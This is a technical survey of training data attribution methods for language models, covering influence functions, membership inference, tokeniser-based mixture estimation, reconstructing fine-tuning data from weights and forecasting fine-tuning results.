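Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents OLMoTrace retrieves as causes of the output, or even as evidence for it. A model may produce a common phrase without having relied on any particular page that contains it. OLMoTrace also misses training documents that influenced the output but share no wording with it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables, each of which interrupts a match. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points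 below a competing method at ranking the true source.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool on moral judgements by a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning and about 1% were in its decision. Decisions are presumably much shorter than the reasoning before them, which would explain some of the gap. But someone investigating why the model condemned an action would still have found very little training text that matched the decision.

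### Documents that state a fact and documents that teach it

Researchers often test attribution on facts, because a fact seems to have an obvious source. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues traced factual answers from an 8-billion-parameter model to its entire pretraining set of 365 million passages, or 160 billion tokens. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers and scales it to a standard length, so that long passages do not dominate the ranking. It also gives less weight to features the test questions share, such as phrasing. It then ranks passages by how closely their compressed gradients align with the question's.

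Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25, an old search formula that uses no information about the model. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with a query and gives more weight to rare words. The researchers checked whether the ten highest-ranked passages included one that supported the fact. They also gave the finished model one more training step on each retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

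| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state a fact, but the passages TrackStar found had two and a half times as much effect on the model. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, those labelled as stating the fact raised the probability the model gave that fact by only 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar chose.

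Some of the passages TrackStar returned make sense. For a question about one man's native language, it returned a passage stating that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. For the model's wrong answer that "Présent" is an English word, one of the top passages was a web notice repeating that an entry was available only in English. Other passages were irrelevant, such as a podcast announcement returned for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

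The extra training step shows which documents would push the finished model further towards a fact, and these may not be the documents that originally taught it the fact. Chang and colleagues suspect that models learn very common facts early, leaving only small gradients for them by the end of training. The documents that taught the model such a fact could then score poorly because the model had already learned it from them.

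Tracing at this scale also requires a lot of storage. The compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes. At the same rate and with passages of similar length, an index of OLMo 2's 4.6 trillion training tokens would need about 2,500 terabytes.

### Misleading near-matches

BM25 may have succeeded partly because of easy tests, in which the question, the answer and the source all share a rare name. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) designed a harder test. They generated 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist and trained nine open-weight models further on them, so they knew where each model had learned the invented facts. For each article they also wrote an "anti-document", which kept the topic, the name and much of the wording but removed or altered the facts needed to answer the test questions.

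They asked each question plainly and in four disguised forms, then used various methods to search for the source of the model's answer. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a correct source was among the first ten results, averaged over the nine models. The middle column shows results for the best of eleven text-search methods for each model and form of question. The last column shows results for a ranking program that Li and colleagues trained on other articles, with anti-documents as examples of wrong answers.

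| Form of the question | Best text search (%) | Trained ranker (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 77.2 |
| Content words replaced | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| Set within a role-play | 42.9 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 52.2 |

When the question was indirect, even the trained ranker failed more than four times out of five. Its training also required thousands of answers with known sources, which an outside investigator would lack.

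Li and colleagues say that a high rank does not prove that a document caused the answer. In their test, an anti-document counts as a wrong result because it does not support the answer, but it could still have affected the model, for instance by making the name in question more familiar. A developer deciding what to delete from a dataset has to consider this possibility, though someone checking whether an answer has a good source can ignore it.

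### Nudging the model both ways

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reversed the usual calculation. They took a text that the model had written and made two altered copies of the model, one with ten small training steps that made the text more likely and one with ten that made it less likely. They then ran both copies over the training data. The score of a training example x is

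|loss on x in one copy − loss on x in the other|

The reversal works because influence is symmetrical. H is a symmetric matrix, so ∇f′ H⁻¹ ∇L(z) has the same value if the output and the training example are swapped. Nudging the model towards an output and measuring the loss on an example therefore estimates the same quantity as changing the example and measuring the output. Nudging the model equally towards and away from the output improves the estimate, because subtracting one loss from the other cancels the effects of curvature. The steps used a rough version of H that treats every weight separately, so the symmetry is only approximate in practice.

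Berdoz and colleagues tested the method, called DABGO, on small models they had trained from scratch on Wikipedia abstracts and on novels. They scored each method by training the model for one step on the top-ranked examples and measuring how much the probability of the text changed in either direction. With ten examples from Wikipedia, the average change was 78% for DABGO, 57% for BM25 and 9% for TrackStar, which did no better than random choice. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TrackStar because it left out the correction for features shared by all the questions. BM25 did better than DABGO when each method could choose only one example.

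For each of four generated texts, they then retrained the novel-based model without the passages each method ranked highest. Removing DABGO's top passages raised the loss on those texts more than removing those found by BM25, TrackStar or a search based on meaning. This is the right kind of evidence, though four texts are very few. DABGO needs two passes over the whole training set for every output it explains, which rules it out for corpora of trillions of tokens.

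### How well the estimates match retraining

The linear datamodeling score is a common test of attribution methods. Researchers train a model on each of many random subsets of the data. They add up the influence scores of the examples in each subset, then compare the ranking of these sums with the ranking of the retrained models' actual outputs. A score of 1 means the rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) applied TRAK, a widely used gradient method, to GPT-2, using 50 subsets of a small Wikipedia dataset. TRAK scored 0.17, so its estimates held some information but would have been a poor guide to the effect of removing any particular set of examples.

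Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions find the kind of training example that a model's behaviour depends on. In *Under the Influence*, they trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once with all the data and once without the sentences that showed a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. When the full model succeeded and the reduced one failed, the missing sentences must have mattered, so a good method should rank them highly.

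For phrases like "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the pattern. For reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, while BM25 reached 100%. For facts, the figure was at most 35% in one corpus and 26% in Wikipedia. Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy".

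Removing the sentences that state a fact often did not remove the fact from the model. Sindlinger and colleagues took out every sentence that mentioned both parts of a fact, and for less common names every sentence that mentioned either part. The original Wikipedia model got about 660 of the facts that its data supported right, and the retrained model got only 261 of these wrong. Some of its correct answers may have been guesses from a list of candidates, and the filter may have missed alternative names. Still, the experiment suggests that some facts in a model do not depend on the sentences that state them. The researchers trained each model with only one seed, so some of the individual gains and losses could be due to chance.

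*MAGIC* (2025) avoids most of the approximations by working backwards through every step of the actual training run to compute the derivative of the final behaviour with respect to each training example's weight. Its predictions of how the behaviour changes when the data changes are nearly exact on standard measures. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that one such calculation per query is enough to predict the effect of removing any subset of the data.

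The method requires a complete record of the training run. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) notes that the method fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, which removes the variation between seeds, and that it works only if small changes to the data have smooth effects on training. Whether they do depends on the training recipe. A developer who downloads a model has neither the original training data nor its order.

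Estimates from different methods can also disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make about a dataset. This matters to anyone using attribution in a copyright case or to decide which of several suppliers is to blame for a fault.

### Judging attribution by the decisions it improves

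In November 2026, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that attribution be judged by whether it leads to better choices of training data. A list of influential documents is useful only for the training run it describes, but an explanation of why they were influential might carry over to new data. They want researchers to turn such explanations into rules for selecting text and test them against simpler methods, such as quality classifiers. They accept that their position fails if the rules don't select better data for the same total compute, including the compute used for attribution.

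Coalson and colleagues used influence functions to find the sources of toxic language in a 160-million-parameter model. Deleting the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Deleting half of all documents reduced it by 33% but damaged the model's general ability. The ranking identified influential documents but was a poor guide to what to delete, because the document scores mixed up toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers corrected for this and suppressed only the 2% of tokens in the toxic passages, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10.

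Matlin and colleagues also point out that data which once helped a model may now be of little use, because the model has already learned what it can from that data, and that a change to the data can work even if the explanation behind it was wrong. They ran no new experiments for this argument, but Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) applied part of it in a case study of social reasoning. They divided Dolma 3, the public corpus behind Olmo 3, into broad regions and estimated which ones supported different skills. Making the model unlearn the regions linked to a skill harmed that skill more than making it unlearn random text on the same topics.

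The proposal suits laboratories, which decide what data goes into the next model. It is less suited to people who want to know how an earlier model was trained, such as an author whose book may have been used or an investigator looking into a harmful answer. An accurate account of past training is useful to them whether or not it improves later training. Fine-tuners fall in between because they control the new examples but not the original data.

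### What remains possible without the original data

The easiest check is to give the starting model and the tuned model the same inputs. If the starting model already behaves in the unwanted way, the new examples did not introduce the behaviour. If only the tuned model behaves that way, fine-tuning the starting model on similar but harmless data can show whether the content of the examples matters. Betley and colleagues used secure code as this control in their study of emergent misalignment.

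Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can show that a change happened during fine-tuning without identifying everything that caused it. For example, a developer who made this comparison with Kocyigit and Yildirim's contaminated models would have credited the clean examples with an improvement that depended partly on leaked test questions.

Developers can also apply influence functions to their own fine-tuning set, treating the starting weights as given. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) tested this by using LoRA to teach Qwen3.5-4B invented facts, such as the value a made-up function always returns. When one document taught each fact, TRAK found about 90% of the correct documents. When fifty documents taught each fact, TRAK found less than 10% of them, and the share found by EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased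 like the test question reduced TRAK's share to almost zero.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the loss. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the gradient of the usual loss is proportional to 1 − p. When the model has learned a fact well enough that p is 0.99, the token that states the fact contributes only a hundredth of its full gradient, and less important words outweigh it. Yu and colleagues replaced the usual loss with −log(p/(1 − p)), which removes the factor of 1 − p, and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test, this raised the share of correct documents found by the simplest gradient method from 1% to 100%. Across several methods and datasets, the gain was 35 to 72 percentage points.

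These facts were new to the model, so it could only have learned them from the fine-tuning documents. Most behaviour that worries a developer also depends on earlier training. Attribution within the fine-tuning set might show which insecure programs contributed most to making a model malicious, but it could not explain why the same programs had little effect on another model.

Retraining without a suspect group of examples is more reliable than estimating the group's influence, and fine-tuning often takes little enough compute to allow it. A developer could divide 6,000 examples into 20 groups and repeat the run leaving out one group at a time, with three seeds for each. Adding three runs on the full set brings the total to 63. Several seeds are necessary because chance alone can produce a large difference, as it did in the refusal experiments by Cao and colleagues.

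This kind of test can miss examples that duplicate one another. If two groups contain the same flaw, removing either one may leave the behaviour unchanged. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) raises the same difficulty for influence functions, even though it trained 270 small models to check its estimates. A developer who suspects duplicates has to remove them together, which requires knowing what they have in common. Choosing groups by influence score is unreliable. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the scores only weakly matched the effects of removing examples or giving them more weight.

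Customers of a closed fine-tuning service have their own examples but not the model's weights, so they cannot compute its gradients. Zhang and colleagues studied whether gradients from a stand-in model could replace them. For GPT-2, a smaller model of the same design scored 0.165, close to the 0.169 for GPT-2 itself, and one with only 3% as many parameters scored 0.104. Design mattered more than size. In an image task, two stand-ins with about 11 million parameters each scored 0.28 and 0.10, and the better one had an architecture more similar to the target's. Training the stand-in to imitate the target's outputs made little difference.

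They also found that GPT-2's scores were as useful before it had been fine-tuned on the data as after. Keeping the 60% of examples that scored highest gave a lower loss than keeping a random 60%, so a developer could use the method to choose examples before paying for a run. But providers of closed models seldom describe the models' architecture, and the stand-ins in these tests had trained on the same dataset as the target. A stand-in with a different pretraining history may respond to different examples than the target does, just as Qwen and Llama responded differently to the same rewards.

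Zhang and colleagues assume that the investigator has the training data, because without it there are no examples to assign influence to. A developer who has only the model can still investigate whether a particular text was probably in the original data, but that is a different problem with its own methods.

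## Can the missing training data be inferred from the model?

A model's weights, and the files released with it, contain traces of the training data. Researchers have used these to try to infer whether a particular text was in the data, what shares of the data came from different languages or sources, and which public documents would train a similar model. A fine-tuner could use the answers to check whether test questions leaked into the training data, decide which abilities to test for forgetting, or find a substitute for the missing text.

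### Why a low loss proves little

Deciding whether a given text was in a model's training data is called membership inference. The simplest method computes the model's loss on the text and classifies it as training data if the loss is low, because training lowers the loss on the texts it uses. But the loss depends far more on how predictable the text is. A model will predict a standard software licence almost perfectly, even if that copy was not in the training data, and may do badly on a list of serial numbers that appeared there once.

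Other methods try to correct for this. One divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a common compression program, since predictable text compresses well. Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable tokens. The strongest methods compare the model's loss with that of a reference model, ideally one trained in the same way but without the text.

Researchers usually report the AUC, which is the chance that a method gives a random training text a higher score than a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

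Methods for detecting whether a text was in a pretrained language model's training data had AUCs of around 0.7 in early tests. But one widely used test took its training texts from old Wikipedia articles and its other texts from articles written after 2023, so a method could succeed by detecting an article's age. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) found that when one method, Min-K%, had to separate Wikipedia articles in the training and validation parts of the same corpus, the Pile, its AUC fell from nearly 0.7 to about 0.5, which is chance level.

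Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, using Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. No AUC exceeded 0.6 except on code from GitHub, where 0.5 is chance. They attribute the poor results to the amount of training data, most of which a model sees only about once, and to the overlap between texts inside and outside the training set. On average, Wikipedia articles outside the training set shared a third of their seven-word sequences with texts inside it.

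Stronger membership inference attacks help only somewhat. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) trained many reference models to attack GPT-2-style models with up to a billion parameters. The attacks worked, but their AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

### The trace left by one document

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single document changes a model. They repeated the 50-billion-token mid-training of the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with the data in its original order, but replaced a small part of it with new documents. To select these, they paired candidate documents by source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one from each pair. The Allen Institute's own run, identical except for the replacements, showed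 how the model would have turned out without them.

The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the model saw one document once and the other never. Seeing a document raised the probability of its tokens by about 2% relative to its partner, for example from 0.50 to 0.51. The effect was in the expected direction in 85% of pairs, but it was small compared with the variation between documents. The table shows how well an investigator could tell seen documents from unseen ones, depending on which other model was available for comparison. The last column gives the number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

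| Model used for comparison | AUC for one document | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None (loss alone) | 0.519 | Not reported |
| Released checkpoint from before mid-training | 0.603 | 87 |
| Same recipe and data, different seed | 0.745 | 14 |
| Same run without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 13 |

Someone who downloads an ordinary open-weight model is in the top row, or at best the second. To reach the lower rows, they would have to retrain the model on its original data, which they don't have.

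Even the best comparison reveals little about whether a particular document was in the training data. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, it correctly flagged only 3.8% of seen ones. If an investigator checked 10,000 documents, 20 of which were in the training data, the test would flag about 100 unseen documents and probably no more than one of the 20. A refinement that accounts for noise in each document's score raised the share of seen documents flagged to 8.8%.

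A collection is easier to detect than a single document because the small effects add up while much of the noise averages out. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, had also concluded that membership inference works on language models only when the investigator can test many documents together. But the unseen documents used for comparison must come from the same source as the documents being tested. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the model also assigned higher probability to arXiv papers it had not trained on, probably because it had trained on others. This increase was almost twice as large as the effect of training on a particular paper. Without matched papers, an investigator could mistake the effect of training on other papers in a field for evidence that the model had trained on a publisher's articles.

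### Test questions are easier to detect

Fine-tuners often care more about test questions than about single documents, and the evidence on test questions is more encouraging. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using seen and unseen texts matched as closely as possible for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. The best average AUC was only 0.68, which two methods reached, including the simple zlib method.

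Purpose-built mathematics problems were the exception. The more effective methods averaged an AUC of 0.88 on GSM8K questions in the mid-training data, compared with 0.50 on academic papers. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, five of the best methods averaged 0.99 on these questions.

Repetition doesn't explain the difference between kinds of text. Worked GSM8K solutions that appeared only 1.25 times on average had an AUC of 0.90, while web pages that appeared nine times had an AUC of 0.62. Within one kind of text, though, repetition matters a great deal. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Banaei and colleagues detected 6% of the arXiv papers they inserted once and 79% of those they inserted eight times. These figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each repetition level.

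A developer may be able to detect contamination of a mathematics test if they have similar questions that the model can't have seen. The match has to be close, because when Shi and colleagues stopped matching the seen and unseen texts, AUCs moved by as much as 0.42, sometimes up and sometimes down. If a developer has no such questions, the partial-question test that revealed Qwen's knowledge of MATH-500 is a good alternative, but it can miss questions that a model saw without memorising.

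### Training a model to reconstruct the text

All these methods leave the model unchanged. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) instead train it further to bring out traces of its training data that its ordinary predictions don't reveal. They expect a model to reconstruct a text more easily if that text was in its training data. They give the model the opening of a candidate text, let it write 16 or 32 continuations, and use GRPO to reward the ones that share the most words and phrases with the real ending. After 30 to 200 training steps, they measure how closely new continuations match that ending.

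This training could teach the model the candidate text, whether or not the model had seen it before. To limit this problem, the reward in most of the tests compares each continuation with eight endings, seven of them from other candidates, and scores it by the best match. The model therefore gets only a weak hint about which ending belongs to the text.

The method beat the next-best one by 10.7% on average. For AIME problems that the researchers had put into a model's fine-tuning data, the method's AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.78 for the best older method. For arXiv papers in Olmo 3's pretraining data, it was 0.92, compared with 0.82. But on a harder test with Wikipedia articles, it was only 0.61, so the method would rank an unseen article above a seen one about 39% of the time.

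The larger gains may be partly misleading because the arXiv and AIME tests separated seen from unseen texts by date, as the flawed early tests did. When Yin and colleagues split a set of olympiad problems at random, their method scored 0.705, while an ordinary comparison of the tested model's loss with that of Llama 2, its ancestor, scored 0.703. They also don't report a detection rate at a fixed rate of false alarms, which anyone accusing a company of using a text would need. The method looks most useful when the investigator has no related model for comparison and has enough compute for a reinforcement-learning run on each batch of candidates.

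### Estimating languages and code from the tokeniser

The tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, is a better source of information about the data as a whole. Companies publish the tokenisers of even some closed models so that customers can estimate costs. Most developers build theirs by byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts with single bytes, merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text into a new token, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. The order of the merges depends on what the sample contained.

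Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, worked backwards from that order. Suppose the sample was a mixture of English and Python, with a share *a* of Python. Suppose also that "t" followed by "h" occurs 30 times in every thousand characters of English and 10 times in Python, while two spaces in a row occur 5 times in English and 60 times in Python. If the procedure merged the two spaces first, they must have been at least as common in the mixture:

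5(1 − a) + 60a ≥ 30(1 − a) + 10a

This gives a ≥ 1/3, so at least a third of the sample was Python. If "th" had come first, Python would have made up at most a third. Every merge adds more such inequalities, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the shares that come closest to satisfying them all.

Hayase and colleagues tested their method on tokenisers they had trained on known mixtures of ten languages. Their estimates of each language's share were typically wrong by less than a tenth of a percentage point. English sources such as books and web pages were harder to separate because they share most of their vocabulary, and with five sources the typical error was over one point. The researchers then estimated that code made up 63% of the text used to train GPT-3.5's tokeniser, and that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's was in languages other than English.

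These are estimates of the tokeniser's training data, which may differ from the model's. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the first Llama's training data, but the estimate from its tokeniser was 23%. Llama 3's tokeniser copies its first 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's, so most of its merge list reflects OpenAI's choice of text. A tokeniser also carries no information about later changes in the mixture, such as the extra mathematics in mid-training. Companies could easily stop publishing the ordered merge list. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) argues that a model can run without it and notes that the vocabulary alone is harder to exploit.

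A fine-tuner can still use the estimates to decide which languages to include in tests for forgetting. This requires only a rough idea of what the model learned, since the tests will measure how well it handles each language.

### Estimating a fine-tuning mixture from the weights

When a company releases a model both before and after fine-tuning, the difference between the two sets of weights contains information about the fine-tuning data. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to estimate how much of that data came from each of several known categories.

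The checkpoints between the two releases are usually missing, so WARP makes substitutes by blending the weights. If w₀ is the starting model and w₁ the tuned one, each substitute is

w = (1 − t)w₀ + t·w₁

with *t* between 0 and 1. At 15 such points, the method takes example texts from each category and computes the weight change that training on each would produce. It then measures how far this change points towards the tuned model. Examples from a category that made up much of the fine-tuning data should point that way more strongly. A small neural network converts the resulting scores into shares, having learned how to do so from other models fine-tuned on known mixtures.

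The researchers tested this on BERT and the smallest GPT-2. They fine-tuned each model on 40 mixtures for each of four datasets, using 5,000 examples at a time. The mean absolute error in a category's estimated share was as low as 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, compared with 15.4 for both when guessing equal shares. For GPT-2, a category that made up 25% of the data could thus easily be estimated at 15% or 35%.

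Blended weights worked better than real checkpoints from the fine-tuning runs, which had errors of 0.074 and 0.121. Huang and colleagues suggest that a real training path is noisier than a straight line. They also estimated the shares with a simpler method, membership inference, which counted the examples in each category whose loss had fallen enough during fine-tuning. This method beat WARP on two of the four datasets for each model.

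The "categories" were also the labels of small classification datasets, such as news topics or the star ratings of reviews. Code, dialogue and mathematics differ more from each other than these labels do, which could make their shares of a modern model's fine-tuning data easier to estimate. But such models go through several kinds of fine-tuning in succession, which could make the estimate harder. An investigator would also need sample texts from the right sources and, for the more accurate version, dozens of extra fine-tuning runs.

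### Finding data that would train a similar model

For some purposes, a fine-tuner doesn't need the original examples if others have the same effect. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents SELECT, a method that searches a public corpus for such examples using the model's weights before and after fine-tuning. For classification tasks, the tuned model first labels every document. SELECT then computes the weight change each document would cause and builds a set whose combined change points from the starting weights toward the tuned ones.

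SELECT chooses the documents as a set because the best individual matches tend to resemble one another. In a news classification task, training on the 1,000 documents with the highest individual scores gave 48% accuracy, worse than choosing documents at random. The table compares SELECT with random selection and with the tuned model, which was trained on the true data. SELECT and random selection each picked 1,000 documents, while the true datasets had 10,000 examples.

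| Task and model | Random documents | SELECT | True data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, GPT-2 (accuracy, %) | 65.6 | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| Encyclopedia categories, GPT-2 (accuracy, %) | 40.2 | 59.9 | 88.0 |
| Film review sentiment, GPT-2 (accuracy, %) | 55.2 | 63.8 | 80.9 |
| Web text, Llama 3.2 3B (perplexity, lower is better) | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Web text, Llama 3.2 1B (perplexity, lower is better) | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

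SELECT beat random selection every time, but on two of the classification tasks it did far worse than the true data. For the smaller Llama model, choosing the documents with the lowest perplexity did almost as well as SELECT (2.63). SELECT's results also depend on the corpus. When it chose from encyclopedia entries instead of Wikipedia passages, its accuracy on news topics was only 50.5%.

The selected documents were also hardly more similar to the true ones than random documents were, by the researchers' measures of vocabulary and meaning. SELECT therefore finds text that trains a model in a similar way, which might make it useful for replay, but it reveals little about the content of the original examples. It couldn't show whether they included a particular test question or copyrighted article.

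Nobody has reconstructed the pretraining corpus of a frontier model, and methods that compare two checkpoints are unlikely to. Applying them to pretraining would require the random weights from which the run began, which companies seldom release. A straight line from those weights to the finished model would also probably be a poor approximation of the path training took over trillions of tokens. These methods are better suited to learning what a company did between its base model and its chat model, but they need both models. They can't be used this way on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3, which has no public base version.

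## Can the result of fine-tuning be predicted before the full run?

A developer without the original data can still observe how the model responds to new examples. The original training affects fine-tuning only through the starting weights, so the first steps may indicate the final result. If they do, the developer can stop a bad run before paying for all of it.

### A forecast from the dataset and a short trial

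Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *TuneAhead* on more than 1,300 LoRA runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They made many versions of public instruction sets such as Alpaca and Dolly by sampling 500 to 25,000 examples, keeping only certain subjects, or corrupting up to 20% of the labels. They fine-tuned the model on these versions with various learning rates and batch sizes, then measured its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Each result is an average over three seeds.

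For every run they computed 24 numbers, called features. Fourteen describe the dataset, including its size, its share of near-duplicates, the variety of its vocabulary and the starting model's perplexity on it. The other ten come from a trial run of 100 steps, including the initial loss, how quickly and steadily the loss falls, whether successive gradients point the same way, how far the weights move, and how much the model's score on an unrelated task drops. One of the ten is the result of a version of Springer and colleagues' noise test, run on the weights at the end of the trial.

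LightGBM, a standard program for fitting decision trees, then fitted a model to past runs to predict the MMLU score from the features. The table compares this model's predictions for 370 runs left out of the fitting with those of simpler methods. The typical error is the root mean square error, in percentage points.

| Basis of the forecast | Typical error | Forecasts within 3 points (%) |
|---|---|---|
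| Trial loss, extrapolated in a straight line | 7.43 | 32.8 |
| Starting model's perplexity on the dataset | 6.58 | 32.8 |
| Dataset features only | 3.50 | 49.3 |
| Trial features only | 3.38 | 55.6 |
| Speed at which the trial loss falls | 3.33 | 67.5 |
| Scores of much smaller models (ProxyLM) | 2.11 | 85.8 |
| All 24 features (TuneAhead) | 1.47 | 95.1 |

How fast the loss fell was about as informative as all ten trial features together. Adding the dataset features to the trial features cut the error by more than half, probably because the two sets detect different problems. For example, a trial can run smoothly on a dataset full of duplicates, and too high a learning rate can make it unstable even if the data is clean.

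The runs were also easier to tell apart because their MMLU scores varied widely. The reported errors and correlations imply a standard deviation of about 17 points. Even the straight-line extrapolation, with an error of 7.43 points, had a correlation of 0.90 with the true scores. A developer choosing between two decent datasets might care about a difference of one or two points, which is about the size of TuneAhead's error.

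### Deciding which runs to pay for

The forecasts are more useful for rejecting bad runs. Luo and colleagues calculated what would happen if a developer ran the trial for every candidate but completed the full run only for those with a forecast above some threshold. The table shows their results, converted to rounded numbers per 100 candidates. A run counts as good if its true score passes the threshold.

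| Score required (%) | Good runs among 100 candidates | Runs the developer completes | Good runs among those completed | Computation saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44 | 43 | 42 | 52 |
| 55 | 38 | 36 | 36 | 58 |
| 60 | 30 | 28 | 28 | 67 |
| 65 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 77 |
| 70 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 86 |

When the threshold is 55%, almost every completed run meets it. When it is 70%, about three quarters fall short, because few runs score that high and small forecasting errors therefore matter more. The savings also depend on how many candidates are bad, so a developer whose runs mostly succeed would save little.

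The table doesn't include the compute used for the past runs. A full run took about three GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor), so 1,300 runs with three seeds each took about 11,700 GPU-hours. Screening at the 55% threshold saves roughly 1.75 GPU-hours per candidate, so a developer would have to screen nearly 6,700 candidates to save as much compute as the past runs used.

The threshold is also set as an absolute score rather than as an improvement over the starting model, so a run could pass it and still leave the model worse than before.

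TuneAhead also divides each forecast into contributions from the individual features, which can suggest what is wrong with a run. In one example from Luo and colleagues, the forecast was 21.2% and the run scored 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The trial loss had been unstable, and the dataset contained many duplicates and outliers. After they reduced the learning rate to a third of its original value, adjusted the optimiser, and removed near-duplicates and outliers, the score rose to 48.7%.

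This is a large improvement, but it would still count as a failure at the 55% threshold. Luo and colleagues made all the changes together, so the result doesn't show which one helped, or whether a lower learning rate alone would have been enough. The contributions explain why the predictor gave a low forecast, but the model may have done badly for other reasons.

### One predictor for each model and each score

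A predictor trained on Qwen runs does not transfer unchanged to another model. Luo and colleagues trained new predictors on 400 runs of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 450 runs of Qwen2-0.5B. The typical error rose to 5.02 points for Llama and 3.75 for Qwen2-0.5B. They attribute this to the smaller number of runs, which is plausible, but Llama may instead be harder to predict. They did not check by training a predictor for the original model on only 400 runs.

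Each predictor also forecasts a single score. To forecast scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, Luo and colleagues had to evaluate all the tuned models again and train another predictor, which had an error of 2.17 points. A developer could not tell from a good MMLU forecast that the model will stop refusing harmful requests, and Luo and colleagues caution against using TuneAhead as a safety filter.

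One of the dataset features appears to require the missing pretraining data. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ P(w) log(P(w)/Q(w))

where P(w) is the share of token w in the fine-tuning dataset and Q(w) is its share in the pretraining text. A high value means that the dataset uses many tokens that were rare in pretraining. For Qwen, whose pretraining text is undisclosed, Luo and colleagues take Q from what they call "a reference pretraining corpus" without naming it. The feature therefore compares the dataset with some substitute, and nobody outside Alibaba can check how closely the substitute resembles the real thing.

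This probably matters little for the forecast, because a developer can compute the most influential features from the weights and the new dataset. These were the stability of the trial loss and the flatness measured by the noise test, followed by outliers and duplicates. Perplexity under the starting model also measures how unfamiliar the new data is, without a substitute corpus.

The paper reports its learning rates inconsistently. Its description of the experiments gives 0.00001 to 0.00003, but its breakdown of the results gives 0.0002 and 0.0003, about ten times higher. Higher rates cause more forgetting, so anyone applying the method would want to know which range it covers.

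### How long the trial should be

TuneAhead's error was 3.50 points without a trial and 1.47 with a 100-step trial. Extending the trial to 200 steps raised the share of forecasts within 2 points only from 82.5% to 82.8%, and increased the average trial time from 8 minutes to 12.

Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, offer a theory of these diminishing returns. Let R be the final score and I_c everything the developer knows after c trial steps. The best possible forecast still has an expected squared error of

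E[Var(R | I_c)] = E[Var(R | I_∞)] + V(c)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain after watching the entire run, so no trial can remove it. V(c) is the extra uncertainty from having seen only c steps. Each training step uses a random batch of examples, which adds noise that training averages out only gradually. The paper shows that, under standard assumptions about training near a stable solution, V(c) eventually shrinks no faster than K/c^a, where K sets the amount of uncertainty and a sets how quickly it falls.

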